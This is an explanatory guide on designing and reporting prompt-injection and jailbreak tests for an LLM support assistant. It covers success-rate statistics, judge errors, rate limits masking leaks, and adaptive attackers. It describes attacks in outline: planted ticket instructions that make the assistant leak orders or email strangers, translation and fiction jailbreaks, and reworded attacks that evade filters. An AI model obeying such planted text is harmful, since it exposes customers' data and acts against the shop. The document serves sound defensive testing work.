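There is some evidence that exploration helps find failures. *CART* (2026) describes automated testing that starts broadly and uses each result to help choose the next attack. This method found more failures than replaying a fixed set of attacks on every system where the researchers could compare the two, with the largest difference in tests of agents. But replaying fixed attacks is a weak baseline, and Dingeto and Leeney couldn't rule out that adapting to results works no better than retrying with new wording. Some of the benefit may come from trying more varied attacks.

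Exploration also helps because ordering tests by expected harm favours whatever the tester already suspects. Pulse Security cites another testing manual, OSSTMM, which warns that testing only the "important" parts of a system misrepresents its overall security. The tester should therefore spend some of the eight hours on parts that scored low, such as uploaded photographs.

The tester can decide when to move to another entry point by using the rule that *Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses to decide when to stop collecting agent conversations. If a share p of attempts would show new behaviour, the chance of seeing none in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when n is 3/p. After 30 file attacks with no new behaviour, the tester can therefore be roughly 95% confident that fewer than one in ten further attempts of the same kind would show any.

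The rule assumes that the tester decided on 30 attempts in advance and that future attempts will resemble past ones. The second assumption fails if the tester learns from each attempt or an attacker has a better idea. Thirty unsuccessful attempts are a good reason to try another entry point, but they don't show that uploaded files are safe.

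## Judging a test when the model's answers vary

The support assistant may ignore a planted instruction in one run and follow it in the next, even when the tester changes nothing. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely token. A tester could remove most of the variation by setting the temperature to zero, but the shop's customers would still use the assistant at its normal setting.

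Conditions change too. The model's supplier may release a new version. Earlier messages stay in the prompt, so the same request has different text around it in the tenth message than in the first. A newly closed ticket can change which old tickets the search retrieves.

A refusal on the first try is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model. On a single try, a judge model counted no successes. After 100 tries of each request at an ordinary temperature, it counted at least one success for 25 of the 50. One of the researchers checked informally and put the figure at about 21.

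One success is stronger evidence, because it proves that the attack can work. It still doesn't show how often.

### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the detection rule counts as successful. To interpret a reported rate, a reader needs to know the number of runs, how many attempts the attacker had in each run, and the detection rule. Many researchers instead use the name for the share of attack goals achieved at least once in some number of tries.

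Suppose the tester runs the planted-ticket test case with five wordings, 20 times each, and one wording leaks an order six times. All of these results are correct:

| What the tester counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Attempts with the successful wording | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Wordings that succeeded at least once | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Test cases that succeeded at least once | 1 of 1 (100%) |

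Published attack success rates differ in the same way. Those for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 model include 1.4% and 63%. The 1.4% comes from Anthropic's own test of a browser agent with safeguards on, and counts individual attempts. The 63% comes from the security firm Gray Swan and allows the attacker 100 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The attacks and safeguards also differed, so a buyer can't tell from these two numbers which product is safer.

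Unequal numbers of attempts can make one attack look better than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a study in which one attack method scored 89% and another scored 31%. For each request, the first method had 392 answers to choose from and the second had one. Even if each try had only a 1% chance of success, 392 tries would produce at least one success about 98% of the time.

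They also sent each of 160 plain requests, with no attack, to a Llama 2 model 50 times at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on that model. The two teams used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but the attack's design probably doesn't explain most of its success.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks reversed when they changed how many answers each attack could draw. An attack that repeatedly rewrites a request had a 64% success rate with up to 25 answers, while one that wraps the request in a science-fiction story had a 32% success rate with only one. With up to five answers each, the story attack's rate was 66% and the rewriting attack's was 16%. The number of answers may not explain the whole change, because the rewriting attack was also cut from five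 starting points to one.

Some developers don't publish enough results for a fair comparison. In mid-2026, the technology news site VentureBeat found that Anthropic gave prompt injection results for several numbers of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score, and Google published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

### What zero successes can rule out

The stopping rule for exploration used (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of n failures in a row when each independent run succeeds with probability p. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest success rate that n clean runs leave plausible:

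p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a success | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

For more than about 30 runs, 3/n is close enough.

The shop's plan calls for 20 runs of each wording, so an attack that works one time in seven could still produce a clean result. A wording that works 2% of the time has a 67% chance of failing in all 20 runs. If all five wordings in a test case fail every time, the tester has 100 failed attacks and can put the average success rate across the five below 3%. One of them could still work 14% of the time if the other four never do.

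A matching bound applies to an attack that never fails. After N successes in N runs, the lower end of a 95% interval for the success rate is 0.025^(1/N). *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) uses this formula to decide when a unanimous vote is convincing, and it also works for repeated attacks. It takes six straight successes to show that an attack works more than half the time. The shop rarely needs to know that about a data leak, since even one leak is unacceptable, but a developer trying to reproduce the fault might.

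### Repeated attempts

If an attack works 2% of the time, the probability that it succeeds at least once in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. An attacker typing into the shop's chat window has to make those tries one by one, and the shop might notice. An attack planted in a support ticket gets another try whenever a customer asks about a late parcel.

This calculation assumes that every attack has the same chance of success on every try, and measured results suggest otherwise. Gray Swan's test of Opus 4.5 reported results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Another VentureBeat article gives results for Opus 4.6 controlling a graphical interface without safeguards. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried five harmful tasks 25 times each on an agent running a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*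 describes. The third column below shows what each first-try rate would predict if every attack were equally likely to work:

| Test | First try | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, 10 tries | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, 100 tries | 4.7% | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, 200 tries | 17.8% | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 25 tries | 57% | Over 99.9% | 80% |

The most likely explanation is that some attacks work often and others almost never. Suppose ten attacks have an average success rate of 20% on a single try. If two always work and eight never do, only those two will ever succeed, however often the tester repeats them all. If each works one time in five, nearly all ten will succeed at least once within 20 tries.

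Chouldechova and colleagues saw this when they varied the temperature of two older Llama models. The first-try success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose steadily, as more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. A tester should therefore keep the results for each wording separate and not put an overall average into the formula. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting how success grows with the number of tries.

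### Why more repeats don't replace more attacks

Running one wording of an attack 299 times without a success is good evidence about that wording under those conditions, but poor evidence about new attacks.

Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes how Anthropic hired an outside firm to test whether prompt injection could get past the automatic safety check in its coding agent, Claude Code. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for Claude Code that worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

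If the firm's 720 runs had been independent draws from all possible attacks, the upper bound would have been 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario share the same idea, so it is safer to count 72 scenarios. That gives an upper bound of about 4% on the share of similar scenarios that would succeed within ten tries. Neither bound covers Rehberger's attack, because the pool the firm drew its scenarios from contained nothing like it.

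The same caution applies to Anthropic's result for its later model Opus 5. Anthropic reported no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3% for scenarios of the same kind. That is a real achievement, but attackers choose their own scenarios, which can matter a lot. When CAISI's red team wrote new attacks for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent, the strongest succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the team had not used to develop it, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack.

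Developers also train their models against well-known attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated the common robustness tests, so the tests could no longer show much difference between the models. Willison (2026) looked at a case with 6,000 failed attempts and still advised against any production system in which a prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

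For the shop, this affects how to divide a fixed number of runs. With 100 runs, the tester could try five wordings 20 times each or 100 wordings once each. The first gives a usable estimate of how often each wording works. The second covers more of the variety of possible attacks, but would probably miss any that rarely work. A sensible compromise is to try many wordings a few times each, then repeat the most promising ones.

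### Detection rules and what they miss

A success rate can also be wrong because something miscounted the successes. Testers use five main kinds of detection rule:

| Detection rule | Example for the support assistant | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Text pattern | Search the reply for an order number | Numbers spelled out in words; it also flags harmless matches |
| Planted secret | Put an invented code in a test order, then search replies and emails for it | Leaks of other details, or of the code in translated or broken-up form |
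| Tool log or state change | Check where the email tool sent a message and whether the payment record changed | Harm done only in words, such as a false promise; actions that no log records |
| Model judge | Ask another model whether the reply promises an improper refund | Successes in an unfamiliar form; it also raises false alarms |
| Person | Have a support manager read the transcript | Rare successes, if there are too many transcripts to read |

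Planting a secret code avoids many false alarms because no legitimate email to a stranger would contain it. The shop can identify leaks and unauthorized emails mostly from tool logs, as in the planted-ticket test case. It needs a person or a model to judge the answer when the problem is the wording, such as when the assistant promises a refund that the policy forbids.

Checking answers for refusal phrases can greatly overstate an attack's success rate. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates a harmful request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. A rule that counted any answer without a familiar refusal phrase as a success put the attack's success rate at 96.0% across three models. A trained classifier put it at 62.7%, and a model judge following detailed instructions put it at 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31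 only translated the request back into English.

The model judge is not always the strictest detection rule. For the science-fiction attack, it found a success rate of 37.3%, while the classifier found no successes. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels for most of these answers, so they could show that the detection rules disagreed but not how often each was right.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) used human labels for 596 answers from a standard test set. People considered about 45% of the attacks successful. Gao's error figures imply that a dedicated classifier would have reported 53%, and three general-purpose model judges 36%, 8% and 3%. Those three were small models with untuned instructions, so a tester could get more accurate results, but the spread is too large to leave the judge out of a report. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a study of attacks that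 run over several messages, two newer judges differed by about 30% on the success rate against each of two models.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for answers to harmful requests and found that four judges did little better than chance on a balanced subset. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes. Attacks that generate many answers benefited most from false alarms. In one comparison, the attack that had ranked first came last once the researchers corrected for these errors.

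However, people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded the plain refusals that any judge would get right, so the remaining answers were unusually hard for the other judges. Agreement can be much better in an easier setting. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people labelled 136 of 300 answers unsafe and a model judge labelled 150 unsafe, though they could still have disagreed about individual answers. The shop therefore has to check its judge on its own transcripts.

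### Correcting for an imperfect judge

To make that check, people label a sample of transcripts that the judge has also scored. The tester then calculates two figures:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of true successes that the judge catches.
- **Specificity** is the share of true failures that the judge correctly calls failures.

The rate that the judge reports includes the successes it catches and the failures it wrongly flags:

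observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that statisticians have used since 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95 flags 8% of the shop's 900 runs testing for improper refunds. The corrected rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5%. Of the 72 flagged runs, about 43 would be false alarms. Runs without an improper refund are so much more common than runs with one that even a 5% false-positive rate produces most of the flags.

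False alarms matter even more if a single success in 20 tries fails the test. With the same specificity, a wording that never works would still have a 64% chance of being flagged at least once. A person should read the flagged transcripts before the tester reports a failure. Reading 72 transcripts is manageable, but it won't recover the successes that the judge missed.

The corrected figure is also uncertain. If people had labelled 100 successes and 100 failures to measure the judge's accuracy, Lee and colleagues' recommended interval would run from 0% to about 8%. Most of that uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's specificity. With 500 labelled failures, the interval narrows to between 0.4% and 6.6%. Failures are easy to find, but the tester may have to write some of the successes, and these could be easier to judge than real ones. The formula also treats the 900 runs as independent,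 so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

A result below zero means the judge flagged fewer runs than its measured error rate would predict. The tester should report zero and recheck the judge's specificity.

These measurements may not carry over to another model. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time and a judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each, it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against sharing one set of labels across models without justification. If the shop changes its model, it should label a new sample before claiming the assistant has improved.

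### From technical success to a pass criterion

A correctly counted success may still be harmless. CAISI's average success rate of 57% covered five tasks, which ranged from sending an innocuous email to downloading and running a malicious program. The average hides the result that matters most. CAISI notes that the malicious program was both dangerous and often successful, and that a rare theft of many files can deserve more attention than a frequent harmless email.

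The list of forbidden requests can be faulty. Chouldechova and colleagues read 160 supposedly harmful requests from a published test and found one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. In a category about political activity, they judged that complying would clearly break the provider's policy for only one of ten requests. A model that answered the other nine would have looked unsafe even though it had done little or nothing wrong.

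Harm also depends on context. OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of whether a price quoted by a chatbot would be legally binding. The application's owner has to decide how much harm to accept. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, rejects any universal baseline. A medical diagnosis tool needs a stricter standard than a general enquiry service, so each organisation must set its own threshold.

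At the shop, the people who named the three harmful effects should set the limits too, before they see any results. These criteria are invented:

| Effect | Who decides | Pass criterion for each test case |
|---|---|---|
| Data leak | Data protection manager | No successes, and ticket search passes its direct check |
| Rogue email | Head of customer support | No successes, and the email tool rejects outside addresses |
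| Improper refund | Payments manager | At most one success in 100 runs, and an alert for every refund |

One success in 100 runs gives a 95% upper bound of about 4.7% on the success rate, so the payments manager is in effect accepting that the attacks tested could succeed up to about one time in 20. That might be reasonable for kettle refunds, which the shop can stop.

The first two criteria include direct checks because it takes many runs through the model to show that a leak is rare enough. Suppose 200 customers a month ask questions that retrieve the planted ticket, and the shop wants no more than a 5% chance of any leak in a month. The attack would have to work less than 0.026% of the time. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 11,700 runs without a leak, or 32 hours at ten seconds each, and the result covers only the wordings tested. If the fix is in the ticket search code, a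 few direct queries to the search can confirm it.

### Tests of normal use

The normal-use checks, which catch an assistant that refuses everything, need a pass criterion too. IMDA's guide recommends testing whether an application remains helpful when handling undesirable content and sensitive data, because safeguards can make it too conservative.

Current models that refuse more malicious requests often refuse more legitimate ones too. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity tests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more legitimate ones. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model tested, and refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 without the extra safeguards it uses in production. For the released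 product, the company temporarily chose a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it worked to reduce false alarms.

The normal cases that best reveal overcaution are those that resemble attacks. A customer might ask the assistant to send a receipt to a new email address, claim a second refund because the replacement also arrived broken, or upload a letter that includes the words "ignore my previous message". The shop needs to decide the correct response to each before testing. If the email tool now rejects outside addresses, the assistant should explain how to update the account rather than just refuse.

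The same bound applies to these tests. If the shop wants 95% confidence that the assistant mishandles fewer than one in 20 legitimate requests, the assistant must handle 59 different requests, typical of what customers ask, without a failure. The tester should run them on the same configuration as the attacks. Otherwise the shop could pass the attack tests with a strict filter and the normal-use tests without it.

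## What a clean result shows, and what a report must record

An application can pass a test because it resisted the attack or because the attack never reached the part that would have failed. Both cases appear as the same zero in a results table. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a small experiment whose targets were simple enough to inspect, so a reader can tell the two cases apart.

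### Seventeen probes against four targets

Maiorano wanted to know which kind of defence stops which of the dangers on the OWASP list. The experiment used four stand-ins for an LLM application. Each was a small web server that mostly echoed what it received, and none contained a model. They had different defences:

- The first had none. It revealed its system prompt on request, gave out invented credentials and showed its list of tools to anyone.
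- The second had only a refusal filter, made of eight text patterns that match well-known attack phrases.
- The third had only budget controls, which capped the length of answers, allowed a single model and accepted at most five requests per second from one address.
- The fourth had all of these, plus a login for the tool list and a scrubber that removes credentials from prompts and answers.

A scanner sent the same 17 attack requests, called probes, to each target in ten runs. The probes covered five of the ten categories in OWASP's 2025 edition. The other five, which include supply chain and data poisoning, concern parts the stand-ins didn't have. Before the first run, Maiorano finalized the probes and predicted how each would fare against each target.

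A finding here is one response that shows a weakness. The scanner sent probes to several web addresses on each target, so one probe could produce several findings.

| Category (2025 edition) | Probes | No defences | Refusal filter only | Budget controls only | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
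| Excessive agency | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System prompt leakage | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

All ten runs gave identical counts, as they should with a target that has no model. The repetition therefore doesn't measure how much a real assistant's answers would vary.

The totals fall steadily, but the table doesn't support Maiorano's account of which defense deserves credit for which category. In the abstract, Maiorano credits the refusal filter for the results on prompt injection and system prompt leakage, and the budget controls for those on disclosure and unbounded consumption. However, prompt injection and system prompt leakage were also zero on the target with only budget controls. By the same reasoning, the budget controls would deserve credit for four of the five categories.

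### How a rate limit hid a leak

The zero for sensitive information disclosure is the most important result in the table. The budget controls do not stop an answer from containing a secret, and the target behind them still gave out its invented credentials. The scanner missed the leak because it sent all its requests in quick succession from one address. Its disclosure probes took several steps, and the rate limit began returning errors before they reached the step that would have leaked the credentials.

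The same limit silenced the prompt injection and system prompt probes, which arrived while it was still rejecting requests.

An attacker who sent one request per second would have stayed under the limit and obtained the credentials. Maiorano also warns that a company might later raise the limit for its heaviest users and so expose a leak reported as closed in its tests.

Maiorano makes a related slip in the discussion, describing a company with only a refusal filter as coincidentally protected against disclosure by the rate limit. The refusal-only target had no rate limit, and it produced nine disclosure findings, as many as the target with no defences.

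The zero for disclosure in the last column doesn't show that the credential scrubber works, because the fully defended target also had the rate limit. Excessive agency is the only category in which it's fairly clear which defense removed the findings, since they survived both the filter and the budget controls and disappeared once the tool list required a login. But the three probes only checked what a stranger could learn about the available tools, so a support assistant could pass all three and still give improper refunds.

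Maiorano's written predictions made the problem visible. The budget controls should have let through the prompt injection, disclosure and system prompt probes, so three zeros on one target needed an explanation. Before each attack, the shop's tester can likewise write down what the map of the support assistant suggests will happen. If the email tool accepts any address and no email goes out, the tester should find out why before reporting a pass. It also helps to run the attack on a copy of the assistant with the defences switched off, because an attack that fails there too may be a broken test.

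The master's thesis *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (Jannawar, 2026) describes the same problem in a tool that scores each response and builds new attacks from the most promising ones. If the tool sends requests faster than the target accepts them, it scores the resulting errors as failed attacks and may discard an attack that would have worked.

Testers should use the production configuration, including its rate limit. They can send the attacks slowly enough to stay under the limit and test the limit separately. For each unsuccessful run, the log should also show whether the model ignored the attack, a filter blocked it, or it never arrived.

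### Rewording the attacks

In a second test, Maiorano used a separate set of 60 attack prompts to see what would happen if an attacker changed the words. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote five new versions of each prompt, instructed to keep the intent but avoid the original trigger words. This time Maiorano paused between requests to stay under the rate limit.

| Category | Originals that the refusal filter blocked | Rewordings that it blocked | Drop |
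|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 15 points |
| System prompt leakage | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 40 (0%) | 25 points |

The drops depend on only six blocked originals, so their exact size means little. The refusal filter reduced prompt injection findings to zero in the first experiment, but on this larger set it let through 16 of 20 attacks before any rewording. The filter's patterns and that experiment's 17 probes share several stock attacks, so the first result mostly confirmed that the filter recognises phrases it was written to recognise.

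When requests arrived slowly, the budget controls in Maiorano's test blocked none of the 60 original attacks and none of the 300 rewordings. Maiorano also reports that these controls held up under rewording, with no drop in the block rate, but that rate was already zero. A cap on requests probably does keep limiting costs however an attacker phrases them, because it doesn't depend on their wording, although this test can't show that. In an earlier version without pauses, the target with budget controls appeared to block at least 98% of the attacks, almost entirely because of the rate limit.

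Another target was a real Gemini model behind the full set of defences. It blocked exactly as many attacks as the refusal filter alone, and Maiorano concluded that the model's safety training had added nothing measurable. The result may instead be due to the detection rule, which counted an attack as blocked only if the response was an error or contained the filter's own refusal phrase. If Gemini refused in different words, the rule would have counted the attack as getting through.

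An earlier rule made the opposite error. It treated "I'm sorry" as a refusal, but the fully defended stand-in used those words in every reply to an ordinary message.

The experiment can't show how well any of these defences would protect a real product. The main targets contained no model, the probe set was tiny, and one person designed the targets, the probes and the scoring. The scanner isn't public, although the results and targets are. Maiorano checked only 15 of the 300 rewordings by hand to see whether they kept the original intent. The rate-limit problem, however, could affect any fast automated test of an application that limits requests.

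### Attackers who adapt

Gemini reworded the attacks without knowing which ones the filter had blocked. A real attacker can see the result of each attempt and adjust the next one, which a fixed set of attacks can't reproduce. Two studies from 2026 measured how much difference this adjustment makes.

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven existing defences against indirect prompt injection on two small open models. For each defence, they recorded the highest success rate among fixed attacks and the highest among adaptive attacks. On one model, the average across the seven defences rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On the other, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

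Part of the increase may come from the choice of cases. The researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases, but ran the adaptive attacks, which cost much more, on only 40 that they had selected as vulnerable. The comparison is good evidence that low scores against fixed attacks can be misleading, but it gives a poor estimate of how misleading they are.

The other study concerns much stronger models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report that the fixed attacks in early tests had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. They built an attacker from 16 AI agents that share notes and learn from each attempt, and tried it on 100 invented scenarios. In each scenario, the attacker had to make the model call a tool unrelated to the user's request.

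The most robust model they tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 87% of the scenarios when the attacker had 150 attempts, and in 66% with the full budget of up to 320. The researchers had switched off the defences outside the model, so a finished product might do better. The tool calls were not necessarily harmful, so these figures don't measure damage.

Gemini 4 Argon also powered the attacker in that test. When the researchers used three weaker Gemini models instead, none of them broke Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario within 150 attempts. A tester with one of those attackers could have reported a perfect result for a model that a stronger attacker broke 13 times in 100. A report should therefore name the target, the attacking model and the number of attempts it was allowed.

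An adaptive attacker can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the defence. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training models to resist injection, describes trying an existing adaptive attack tool. For most combinations of model and defence, the tool never had a success to learn from, so it couldn't improve its attacks. The paper doesn't count these runs as evidence of robustness and claims protection only against fixed attacks. A testing firm whose adaptive attacker finds nothing for the same reason should be equally careful in its report.

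Most small companies can't run thousands of adaptive attacks, but they can choose better fixed ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models. They found at least one successful attack on every model. Attacks that succeeded against the more robust models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way around. The shop's tester should therefore prefer attacks that have worked against robust models.

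The shop can also rely less on the model's resistance. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of nine defence configurations against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that depended on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in application code that examined each answer before the user received it let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks. Those secrets were planted for the test, and a customer's order details would probably be harder for a filter to recognise. Making the support assistant's email tool reject outside addresses would be simpler.

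### What a finding must record

Web testers already have a standard form for reporting flaws. In the *Reporting* chapter of its web testing guide, OWASP asks for a reference number, a title, the likelihood and impact, a risk level, how to exploit the flaw, and how to repair it. This is usually enough for an ordinary web flaw. If a page shows another customer's order, for example, a developer can open the page and see the flaw.

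The chapter doesn't require a report to include the model version, the number of runs or the detection rule. If a report omits them, a developer could easily dismiss a real flaw in the support assistant. When one wording of the planted ticket leaks an order in 6 of 20 runs, a developer who tries it once has a 70% chance of seeing no leak.

Forms for reporting flaws to AI companies have similar gaps. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems, with 7 to 53 fields each, and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that a useful report needs the model, its version and how the user reached it, such as through a website or another company's product. Most systems collected only the model's name or left the other details to a free-text box. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, consistent practices for transparent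 and reproducible AI evaluations are only beginning to emerge.

The leak through the planted ticket could appear in a report like this, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | F-03 |
| Taxonomy label | OWASP LLM Top 10 2026: sensitive information disclosure; also prompt injection and excessive agency |
| System and model version | Support assistant build 214, with the supplier's exact model identifier and the test dates |
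| Configuration | System prompt version 31; normal temperature; all production filters on; ticket search returns any customer's closed tickets; email tool accepts any address |
| Entry point | Past ticket, written by a former customer |
| Inputs | Five wordings of the planted paragraph and the second customer's question, stored in an encrypted appendix |
| Runs and successes | 6 of 100 valid single-turn runs, all with wording 4 (6 of 20); 7 more runs invalid because the search didn't retrieve the ticket |
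| Unsuccessful runs | In all 94, the ticket reached the model, which made no email call; no filter or limit intervened |
| Detection rule | The tool log shows an email to any address except the customer's own, containing the order number or delivery status |
| Observed effect | The order number and delivery status reached the tester's mailbox |
| Severity | High, because the shop can't recall an email and the ticket could affect anyone who asks a similar question |
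| Fix | Limit ticket search to the current customer's tickets; restrict the email tool to the address on the account |
| Retest | Date, new build number, and the results of direct checks on the search and the email tool |

The report must give the exact model identifier because some suppliers offer names that always point to their newest model. The configuration matters just as much, since the shop could cause or fix this leak without changing the model. Severity has its own row because the success rate doesn't measure harm.

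The taxonomy label lets the shop look up general advice on that danger and collect every finding about disclosure from several years of reports, provided each label gives the edition. But a developer repairing the leak needs the entry point, the configuration and the observed effect. Longpre and colleagues' reporting form takes its categories of flaws from OWASP's lists and has separate fields for harm, severity and steps to reproduce the problem.

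Once the shop limits ticket search to the current customer's tickets, the planted ticket never reaches the prompt in the retest, and the test case as written would count every run as invalid. Reporting "0 of 100" would repeat the mistake in Maiorano's table, where a blocked probe looked like an attack the model had resisted. The tester should report that the search no longer returns the ticket and that the email tool rejects outside addresses. If the shop also wants to know whether the model follows planted instructions, the tester can put the same paragraph in an uploaded file.

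### Reporting rates and gaps

OWASP AI Exchange asks testers to report how often they could reproduce a finding, since a single pass or fail can't describe behaviour that varies between runs. The owner sets the pass criterion, so a report should give the rate, the criterion and the verdict. A reader with a stricter standard can then use the rate to reach a different verdict.

A rate should also be calculated using only the tests that apply, because including the others makes an application look safer. Jannawar's thesis used a library of 279 attack prompts, 82 of which apply only to applications that retrieve documents. One results table marks those 82 as not applicable to a basic chatbot but still includes them in the total, so its 111 detections give a rate of 39.8%. Dividing by the 197 prompts that applied gives 56%. The thesis describes its overall rates as "expected", so these figures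 are better treated as an example of the arithmetic than as measurements.

OWASP AI Exchange also requires the tester to agree on the minimum coverage before testing, including which parts to test, how deeply and with how many attacks. The report must then list anything untested, because "coverage gaps are findings". The guide applies this to document retrieval too. If nobody tested a route by which documents enter the store, the report should record that as a finding so that readers don't assume the route is safe.

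Agreeing on coverage before testing prevents the tester from later defining it as whatever there was time to do. A gap recorded as a finding usually gets a reference number and a person responsible for it, who can order the missing test, remove the feature, or accept the risk in writing. OWASP's web guide instead puts lack of time or access under "limitations" in the introduction, where a busy manager may never read it.

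### Two reports on the same assistant

Suppose two suppliers test the same version of the support assistant. The first sends well-known attack phrases through the chat window and arranges the results by OWASP category, as buyers often ask. Its results table has ten rows, one for each entry in the 2026 LLM list, with a tick in every row and nothing else.

The table shows that the supplier considered ten headings and reported no failures. It doesn't show whether a tick means "tested and passed" or only "considered". It also omits entry points, run counts and detection rules, so a reader couldn't tell if a rate limit had stopped most of the attacks. The supply-chain tick is especially doubtful because the supplier worked only through the chat window.

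Published research contains similar tables. In *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Shahin and Alsmadi (2026) wrote ten attack prompts for each category and asked several models whether each prompt was safe. One small model scored 100% on supply chain because it labelled all ten prompts unsafe, but that score doesn't measure the security of any application's packages. All 100 prompts were attacks, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100% in every category. A careful reader can discover this because Shahin and Alsmadi explain how they got their figures, whereas the supplier gives no such explanation for its ticks.

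The second supplier follows the shop's plan but runs out of time. Its report gives successes and valid runs for each combination of entry point and harmful effect:

| Entry point | Improper refund | Data leak | Rogue email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message | 4 of 300 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Uploaded file | 0 of 60 (one wording of each case) | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Help article | Not tested: only staff can edit | Not tested: only staff can edit | Not tested: only staff can edit |
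| Past ticket | Not tested: out of time | 6 of 100 (single-turn only) | 11 of 100 (single-turn only) |

According to the notes under the grid, the supplier completed 1,360 of the 2,100 planned runs, used five wordings per test case except where the grid shows a different number, and didn't use an adaptive attacker. The notes also list what the grid doesn't cover, including the model's training, the installed packages and attacks that run up the computing bill. The direct checks on the search and the tools are in a separate table.

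The shop can see from this report that past tickets need attention first. It can also see that refunds through the chat window fail the payments manager's criterion, because the detailed finding shows that all four successes came from the same 100-run test case. In that test case, customers simply asked to return an unopened, working item after the 30-day limit.

The 200 clean runs for data leaks through chat put the average success rate of the tested wordings below about 1.5%. The 60 clean runs for refunds through files are much weaker evidence. None of the clean results rules out a better attack than those tested.

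The cells without numbers are also useful because they show what was not tested. The shop chose to leave out help articles, but it had planned to test refunds through past tickets and has not yet done so. Planted tickets have already caused leaks and unauthorized emails, so the shop should expect problems with refunds too until someone runs those tests.

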